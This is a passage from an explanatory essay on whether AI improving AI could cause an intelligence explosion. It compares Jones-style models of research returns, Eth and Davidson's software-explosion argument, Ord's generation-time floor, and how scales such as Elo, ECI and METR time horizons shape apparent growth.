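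Sevilla objects to Thorstad on the same grounds, that diminishing returns don't prevent acceleration if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh them. This happens when r is above 1, and growth in the model then becomes infinite in finite time. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1.

The formula L = C × A assumes that software that is 1% more efficient does 1% more research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the strength of the new feedback loop is the effect of better software on AI capabilities multiplied by the effect of higher capabilities on the speed of research. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the growth exponent in the simple model is 1.25. But if a 1% gain in efficiency gave only 0.5% more useful research labour, the exponent would be 1 − 0.5 + 0.375, or 0.875, and progress would slow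 down. Felten's doubt that a more intelligent machine is a much better designer concerns the second of these effects, and it applies even if people do none of the work.

The formula also implies that enough mediocre researchers are equivalent to a brilliant one. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the AI systems in it only become cheaper to run. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

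Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Growth accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. People always keep some of the work in this model, but progress can still speed up indefinitely if their share shrinks quickly enough.

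*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. The threshold need not fall at any particular level of AI capability. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold even when none of them could alone.

### Three cases

Three examples show how much depends on who does the research, on r and on computing power. In each, software efficiency starts at 1.

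**People do the research.** Their effort doubles every year and r is 0.5, so software doubles every two years. This steady exponential growth doesn't lead to an explosion, however long it lasts.

**AI does the research, and computing power doubles every year.** Again r is 0.5. The workforce now grows both because there is more computing power and because the software gets better. Once growth settles down, computing power and software each double every year, so the workforce quadruples. At r = 0.5, those two doublings of effort produce one doubling of software, which matches the yearly rate. Automation has cut software's doubling time from two years to one, where it then stays. This faster exponential growth lasts only as long as computing power keeps growing.

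**AI does the research, and computing power is constant.** This time λ − β is 0.25. For example, λ could be 0.75 and β 0.5, which makes r 1.5. When software doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The next doubling requires twice the gain, so it takes 2/2^1.25, or about 0.84, times as long. If the first doubling takes one year, the next three take 0.84, 0.71 and 0.59 years, and infinitely many doublings take about 6.3 years in total.

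| Who does the research | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, r = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| AI, r = 0.5, computing power doubling yearly | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| AI, r = 1.5, computing power constant | 2 | 4.6 | 57 | 570 | 240,000 |

The bottom two rows are the same after one year and still close after two, although only one leads to a singularity. In the middle row, an observer who saw the doubling time fall from two years to one could also wrongly conclude that an explosion had begun.

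Progress before automation is no better a guide. In the first case, research effort doubles every year and r is 0.5, so software efficiency doubles every two years. It would also double every two years if effort doubled every three years and r were 1.5. But if AI then took over the research with constant computing power, progress would slow down in the first case and accelerate in the second.

Real data have the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months. That rate fits a value of r above or below 1, depending on how fast research effort grew over the same period. Past exponential growth is therefore not evidence for or against an explosion.

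### An explosion from software alone

The main argument that AI could pass the threshold without better hardware comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and they assume the amount of computing hardware stays constant. Better software needs no new factories, so a company could use the improved systems for research almost immediately.

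Eth and Davidson expect a large jump in speed at the start, because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. They estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. However, the first fully capable systems might need a lot of computing power to run. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would then reduce the computing power needed. As a rough guess, Eth and Davidson think software efficiency might go from doubling about every six months to doubling every one or two months.

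In support of the idea of a jump, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. They also explain that earlier feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design software, are a poor guide because those tools helped with only part of the work and people still did the rest. AI could take over a growing share of the whole process, so each software advance would speed up more of it.

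A jump happens only once, though. Eth and Davidson show what would happen next with a simple model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling while the number of researchers only doubles.

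Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between the fizzle and the explosion is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes the same time. The value of r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

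Software progress can be very fast at first even if it slows over time. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. The second doubling takes 19 days, the fifth takes less than five, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite in under three months.

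In this model, steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth steady anyway, by restricting AI research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seemed too slow. They compare this to lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

### Why r might be above 1

Because r also applies to research by people, Eth and Davidson could estimate it before AI takes over the research. They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. Their best guess, after adjusting for constant hardware, is that r is between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" but are not confident either way. Two of their main worries are that researchers need computing power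 for experiments and that training a new system can take months.

It is also uncertain whether r is the right quantity to estimate, because the calculation assumes that every doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency a fixed number of times. Eth and Davidson argue that this is plausible because a good idea often improves software by a percentage, while new ideas get harder to find. They also point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They admit that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a different relationship between research effort and software efficiency could overturn their analysis.

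Felten's model, in which a designer of a given skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence each year, corresponds to β = 1 in Jones's equation. Since λ is at most 1, r could then never be above 1, and AI research could not cause acceleration on its own. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether discoveries in AI add to what earlier discoveries achieved or multiply it. For software efficiency, multiplying is the more natural assumption, because an algorithm that halves the computing power a task needs usually does so whether the task needed a lot or a little.

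Growth could not accelerate forever. Eth and Davidson say that r must eventually fall to 0, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware. But they see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of human researchers. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. People also learn with far less computation than Eth and Davidson expect the first fully automated AI researchers to need for training, which suggests that AI training could become much more efficient.

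*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Its simulations hold hardware constant and use several inputs that are guesses. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The typical outcome is several years of progress in one year, far less than the equations would give if r stayed above 1.

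## The case for a large speed-up that never runs away

Most models of AI improving AI focus on how much each round of research adds to what AI can do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how long each round takes. He concludes that AI could make AI research dangerously fast without producing singular growth, because the time between successive AI systems is unlikely to shrink to almost nothing.

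### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no middle ground between exponential and singular growth. Ord shows that other equations do have a middle ground. His main example is:

dA/dt = A log A

This has the same form as the variant of Felten's model in which a designer adds a fixed percentage. So A grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. The logarithm of A, roughly the number of digits in A, grows exponentially. If capability starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, capability is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

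To test whether a curve reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time that the whole climb takes. If f(A) is the speed of progress at capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The total, from the starting level A₀ upwards, is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, capability becomes infinite at that date. If the total has no limit, capability never becomes infinite.

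The test is easier to follow by adding up the time each doubling takes. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. At p = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite. If the speed is A log A, the doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the speed is A(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n², so the total is finite and capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

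Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) had already used this test in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* to separate singular growth from growth that is merely very fast. They wanted conditions that data centre operators could check against their own records of power use, data transfer and test scores.

Growth like A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003. Although people associate him with the singularity, he thought infinite growth unlikely. Ord says that only a narrow range of equations produces a large speed-up that never runs away, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily move growth outside that range. If improvement were continuous, he would consider this case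 very minor.

### Why the time per generation matters

In a differential equation, a better AI system speeds up research at once. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test the better system before it can help. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for most people to notice, but the steps in AI research may last months or years.

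Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it is constant, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each trip adds, because only finitely many trips can happen by any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per trip around the feedback loop. If improvement is continuous, capability becomes infinite in the time that one trip takes. If each gain arrives only at the end of a trip, capability is 2 after the first trip, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four. The doubling time falls towards zero, but because every trip takes equally long, capability is still finite at any given time. A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't show that a singularity is coming.

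For that, the generation time itself has to approach zero, and quickly enough. Ord's theorem states that growth in steps is singular exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
- The gains in capability add up without bound.

The gains can shrink, as long as their sum has no limit. Moravec's condition on computer speeds follows the same pattern.

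Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth trip takes time 1/n and multiplies capability by 2^A. In the second, the nth trip takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. The second loop reaches infinity, but the first never does, because its trip times don't shrink quite fast enough.

This pair also shows that non-singular growth can be much faster than singular growth at first. If both loops start at a capability of 1, then after four trips the non-singular one reaches a number with 620 digits, while the singular one reaches about 3. A proof that growth isn't singular therefore doesn't show that it will be slow or safe.

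### A loop that gets 10% shorter each time

Suppose each trip multiplies capability by 1.5. The first trip takes six months, and each later trip takes 10% less time than the one before. The trips take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, which add up to 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. Both conditions hold, so capability becomes infinite at month 60.

Now suppose that no trip can take less than one month. The generation time falls to one month after about 17 trips, at month 50. From then on, capability grows by a factor of 1.5 every month. Growth is then exponential again, at about 130-fold a year, compared with 2.25-fold if every trip took six months.

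| Generation time | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 50 | Month 59 | Month 60 | Month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 5.1 | 11 | 26 | 38 | 58 | 130 |
| 10% shorter each trip, floor of one month | 5.1 | 26 | 985 | 38,000 | 57,000 | 7.4 million |
| 10% shorter each trip, no floor | 5.1 | 26 | 985 | 4.9 million | Infinite | – |

The floor makes no difference for the first 50 months, during which capability rises almost a thousandfold. After that, it prevents capability from reaching infinity, which would otherwise happen ten months later.

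### Four phases

Ord thinks a real speed-up could follow a similar course. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI does more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine speeds and the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential only in this phase. When the generation time can't fall much further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before. Capability then levels off as it nears a ceiling.

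In Thorstad's terms, growth would be accelerating for a while and then only accelerated, meaning faster than before but no longer speeding up. He would not call that a singularity, even though years of ordinary progress might take only months.

Ord expects a floor because every way of improving AI seems to take some minimum time. A new generation of chip-making machines can take decades to develop, and a better method of pretraining, the long initial training of a model, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold without improving the model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

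*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which an improvement speeds up research only after a delay. A small extra gain can then lead to a larger one, but it can grow by at most a certain factor during each delay, however many researchers and computers take part. If that factor is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain can at most double every six months. Faster growth requires a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

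### Where the climb might stop

Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict some chaotic systems. Ord lists several lower ceilings that progress might reach first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what other algorithms could do with the same chips. Energy is also limited, because the solar system has only one star and reaching others would take a very long time.

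An explosion could therefore end well below the greatest possible intelligence, and explosions starting from different AI systems could end at different levels. Ord criticises discussions that assume the resulting AI would be nearly omniscient or perfectly rational.

Training data could also limit progress, because existing data contain little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that better software achieves the same results with less data, so progress doesn't depend on finding more. But once AI systems surpass people, they will need better training data than any that exists, and will have to create it themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, and notes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its own successes and failures,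 can already produce data of superhuman quality.

Capability can also hit a ceiling while software keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates but AI capabilities do not, because each gain in efficiency adds less capability than the last.

Capability can keep rising under a limit on its speed of growth, unlike under a limit on its level. The curve approaches a straight line if capability can rise by at most a fixed amount each year, and an exponential if it can rise by at most a fixed percentage. Jafari and colleagues derive speed limits from the power supply, cooling, memory and data connections of a computing facility. They also propose that operators create such limits deliberately, by capping power or requiring a system to pass tests before its development continues.

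These ceilings may all be far away. In Forethought's simulations, software efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its ceiling. At ten times the recent pace, that would take about 7 to 19 months, so the steep phase would end soon, but only after efficiency had improved at least a millionfold.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives another example of a large speed-up below a ceiling. In its main scenarios, capability has a fixed upper limit, and improvements take six months to feed back into research. The paper places artificial general intelligence at half of that limit and superintelligence at four-fifths. In the model, going from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Capability levels off at the same height in both cases. The model's inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

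### What a rising growth rate does not prove

Ord warns against inferring a singularity from rising growth rates. In economists' usual equation, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would imply one. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in the first year and still never become infinite.

No measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole curve, all the way to infinity. Slow growth in one part can be offset by faster growth later. In the worked example, the curves with and without a floor are identical until month 50, so even perfect data from the first four years could not distinguish them.

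If measurements show that a 1% gain in capability speeds up progress by more than 1%, Ord still counts that as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether this effect is getting stronger, and at how far and how fast the generation time can fall, which is a separate question from the size of the gains. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, likewise notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

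The curves are also very sensitive near the threshold, and measures of AI capability are rough. If the estimated feedback is close to the threshold, small measurement errors could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

### The danger of a constant speed-up

Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up shows that progress can be dangerous even if it stays exponential. At that speed, for example, the computing power needed to train a given AI system would halve about every two weeks instead of every 4.5 months.

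Such a speed-up would also widen the gaps between competitors. A company six months behind the leader would trail by what used to be five years of progress, so one company or country would be more likely to dominate. Each new release could be a much larger jump, leaving society less chance to learn from the problems of moderately capable systems before facing very capable ones.

The danger of a large speed-up depends on whether protective measures speed up too. AI might accelerate safety research, but it's hard to see how it could make legislation or public debate ten times faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions would have to respond much faster than they were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

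This argument doesn't infer an explosion from exponential growth, so Felten's objection to that inference doesn't apply. But it does assume that faster research would bring equally rapid gains in what AI systems can do in the world, which Felten doubts.

### How much depends on the floor

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept most of Ord's account, since they don't expect infinite capability either. The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows from the arithmetic of infinite sums if improvements come in separate steps. The open questions are where the floor on generation time lies and what happens when generation time reaches it.

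Ord argues that there is a floor but doesn't estimate how low it is. In the worked example, a three-month floor would end the acceleration after seven trips, with capability up 17-fold and growing fivefold a year from then on. A half-month floor would end it after 24 trips, with capability up about 17,000-fold and growing by about that factor every year afterwards. Capability wouldn't become infinite in a finite time in either case, but most people would call only the second an explosion.

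Training time is an obvious candidate for the floor. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put it at about three months for a leading system, but argued that it could shrink. When training becomes twice as efficient, developers can train an equally capable system in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. By a rough estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the full cycle of research and training goes twice as fast after about six.

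Retraining makes a bigger difference if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, capability becomes infinite after 5 months if there is no retraining, after 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days. Forethought therefore considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely if training still takes three months at the start. It adds that progress could be faster through improvements made after training or reductions in the cost of running a system, since neither requires retraining. Ord's doubts about quick loops apply to these improvements too, because they might run out while the underlying model stayed the same.

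The simulations show that retraining doesn't have to prevent acceleration, but their growth reaches infinity only because training runs can keep getting shorter. Seven halvings would bring a 100-day run below a day, and it isn't clear that a real run could shrink that far. The simulations also assume that enough of the computation can run in parallel.

Research might take some minimum time. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a company with twice as many factories, workers and materials can double its output by doing everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. To go faster, they have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If some steps must follow others, adding AI researchers won't shorten the time those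 steps take, although using faster ones might.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it isn't enough to produce the steady exponential growth of Ord's third phase. Each generation must also raise capability by the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't derive. In Jones's equation, when AI does all the research and computing power is constant, this happens only if the returns to research, r, are exactly 1, which is unlikely.

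Suppose every trip takes one month and the first raises capability by 50%. If r is 1, capability grows about 130-fold in a year. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5, so each trip brings a larger percentage gain than the last, and capability grows about 15,000-fold in a year. Swapping the two values lowers r to 0.67, and capability grows only about 30-fold. Trips take the same time in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much each trip raises capability.

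## How the choice of measure decides whether growth looks exponential

In the models of self-improving AI, capability is a quantity that can double. Doubling has a clear meaning for computing power, because a computer with twice as much does twice as many calculations in the same time. It is much less clear what it would mean for an AI system to become twice as intelligent, or even twice as good at chess. Whether AI capability grows exponentially therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it. On a different scale, the same progress can look linear or faster than exponential.

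### One chess record, two curves

Felten used the nearly linear rise in computer chess ratings as evidence of diminishing returns. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo points really shows exponential improvement, and he replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3*.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% at any level. Felten described an alternative, which he called ExpElo, that exponentiates each rating and makes exactly the same predictions from the ratio between the two. In the usual version of the formula, a 100-point Elo lead becomes a ratio of 1.78 in ExpElo, and 1.78/(1.78 + 1) is again 64%.

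By Felten's figures, the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is growth of 33% a year on the exponentiated scale. Over forty years, that is a gain of 2,000 points or a 100,000-fold increase in strength, and no game result could show that one description is better than the other.

Felten accepted that rescaling can make linear growth in any quantity exponential, by exponentiating it, or exponential growth linear, by taking its logarithm. He asked which scale best captures what people mean by intelligence at the task, and for chess he chose Elo. Arpad Elo proposed the scale long before the debate about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

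Ord leans the other way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calling Elo the logarithm of a more fundamental measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. He finds it unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially. Sami Liedes, a reader of Felten's post, argued that games only show who is better than whom, so any numbers attached to the players are arbitrary and their growth rate is not evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this is "arguably correct for chess".

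That concession weakens his argument considerably. The federation's evenly spaced classes reflect how people like to sort players and don't show that each class adds the same amount of skill. Without a reason to prefer Elo, the chess record supports neither diminishing returns nor exponential growth in skill.

### The ceiling on chess ratings

Felten also predicted that both curves would soon flatten, because no one can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and a game lasts fifty moves. The player then makes about one mistake every two games, so roughly half the games are perfect. Against a perfect opponent, those games should yield half the available points, so the player scores at least 25% overall. That puts the player less than 200 Elo points below perfect play.

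Ken Regan estimated from the error rates of chess programs that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. In 2018 the program Stockfish was rated about 3400, and Felten thought DeepMind's AlphaZero might be at 3500, which would give it 36% of the points against a perfect player. At 50 points a year, ratings could keep rising for only a couple of years.

We can't tell from ratings alone whether he was right. Elo measures differences within a group of players, so anyone who rates programs only against one another has to choose a starting level, and 3600 on one list need not equal 3600 on another. But the best programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced ones, and one would expect such frequent draws near a ceiling. A correspondence chess master who commented on the post doubted that programs were so close to perfection.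 He suggested a more direct test, which is to count how often a program makes mistakes in positions with seven or fewer pieces, where perfect play is known.

Another reader, Michael Morehouse, asked why growth wouldn't be explosive if a skill stopped growing "up" and started growing "out", through endless copies of a near-perfect machine. Felten agreed that people could make the copies but saw little reason to want them. That is a fair answer for chess, but in research or management the number of copies could matter a great deal, and rating a single system would not measure it.

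### What fewer errors are worth

Felten thought many other AI tasks had a clear natural measure, the error rate. In *Singularity Skepticism 4* he considered tasks such as recognising faces, where an AI system's error rate tends to fall exponentially while the human rate stays the same. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one W, and the error rate is e, then the average decision is worth:

R − e(R − W)

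People do the task until AI matches them, so AI adds nothing before then. Afterwards the value rises quickly, then levels off just below R. The table assumes that people make errors 5% of the time and that the AI's error rate halves every year.

| Years after AI matches people | Error rate | Decisions per error | Share of possible gain | Chance of 100 correct decisions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
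| 0 | 5% | 20 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 75% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 160 | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 320 | 94% | 73% |

The number of decisions per error grows exponentially, yet most of the value arrives within two years. Felten says that over a long period, the value curve looks like a single step up. He admits that the model leaves out some benefits. A better solution to one task may improve others, and people may use something more when it improves.

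One reader replied that a sudden step from below human ability to near perfection is a kind of singularity if it happens in enough fields at once. In the model, each decision also has a separate value. If one error ruins a job that takes a hundred decisions, as in the last column, halving a 5% error rate helps little, and later halvings help much more. AI can therefore keep becoming more useful on long jobs well after its error rate on single decisions looks negligible.

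### Two current measures of AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

log-odds of success = a(C − D)

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are their logarithm. The constant a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A statistical fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the scores, so models that never took the same test can still be compared. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, which is why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Those scores don't make GPT-5 15%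 more capable, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The record rose from 136.6 that month to 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) in June 2026, or about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Continuing the line gives 168 for mid-November 2026, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, at 174, at the top edge of the range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

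METR's time horizon uses hours instead of points. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how their chance of success falls for tasks that take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, not how long an AI system can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

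The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but recent growth has been faster. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a recent doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

### Why one line is straight and the other is not

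The index rises by a fixed number of points a year and the time horizon by a fixed percentage. The two look like different accounts of AI progress, but they are closely related. If h is the time horizon and t is the length of a task, METR's curve is:

log-odds of success = b(log h − log t)

This is the ECI formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI plots the quantity inside the brackets, while METR exponentiates it to get hours. Steady progress therefore looks linear on Epoch AI's graph and exponential on METR's, as with Elo and ExpElo. At 4.3 months per doubling, the time horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to about 5 ECI points. Epoch AI could draw an exponential by plotting 2^(ECI/5), and METR gets a straight line when it uses a logarithmic axis.

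Treating hours as units of capability has odd results, though there is a case for hours as the natural unit because people understand them and employers pay for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5.

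The logarithm of task time isn't a perfect scale either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They dispute that equal multiples mean equal progress, but not that time horizons have grown exponentially.

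The ECI doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans, but its units depend on the assumed shape of the success curve and on which benchmarks it includes. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

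### How accurate the time horizons are

The growth rate is better known than any single time horizon. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is wide because few tasks were long enough to test the model's limits. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

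*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in the human task times would affect the trend. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and including people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as one would expect, because multiplying every time horizon by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time.

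The shape of the curve is harder to establish than its recent slope. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several kinds of growth.

METR had warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff found none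 of the results useful. Exponential improvement on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore not extend to other tasks.

### Infinity on one scale but not another

Ord shows that some conclusions depend much less on the choice of scale than others. A growing quantity becomes infinite at a given date if and only if its logarithm does, so taking logarithms or exponentiating can't create or remove a singularity.

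The earlier p = 2 curve, for example, becomes infinite in year 10. It passes 10 in year 9, 1,000 a few days before the end, and a million about five minutes before. Its base-10 logarithm is 1, 3 and 6 at those times, so it climbs far more slowly, but it still passes every number before year 10.

Growth that is merely faster than exponential can look exponential on another measure. In Ord's A log A example, the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. A change of measure can also make slower-than-exponential growth look faster than exponential. On the earlier p = 1/2 curve, the percentage growth rate falls from its initial 10% a year. If we exponentiate that curve, the rate instead rises, reaching 15% after ten years.

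Ord's result holds only for measures that go to infinity together, and some don't. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls by one percentage point a year, from 5% to zero. The average number of decisions per error rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fifth year. Nothing extraordinary happens that year, since accuracy only rises from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained a singularity at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity came from the coordinates, not the black hole itself.

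A time horizon can become infinite in the same way. If an AI system passed every METR-style task, however long, its success rate would never fall to 50% at any length. The system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon wouldn't necessarily speed up the feedback loop, since a time horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of research.

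A measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, can also hide a singularity. In Ord's example, software efficiency goes to infinity but a broader measure of intelligence does not. With unlimited computing power, AI systems might solve every problem with a clear right answer but remain weak at tasks whose results can't be graded automatically.

### Which claims survive a change of scale

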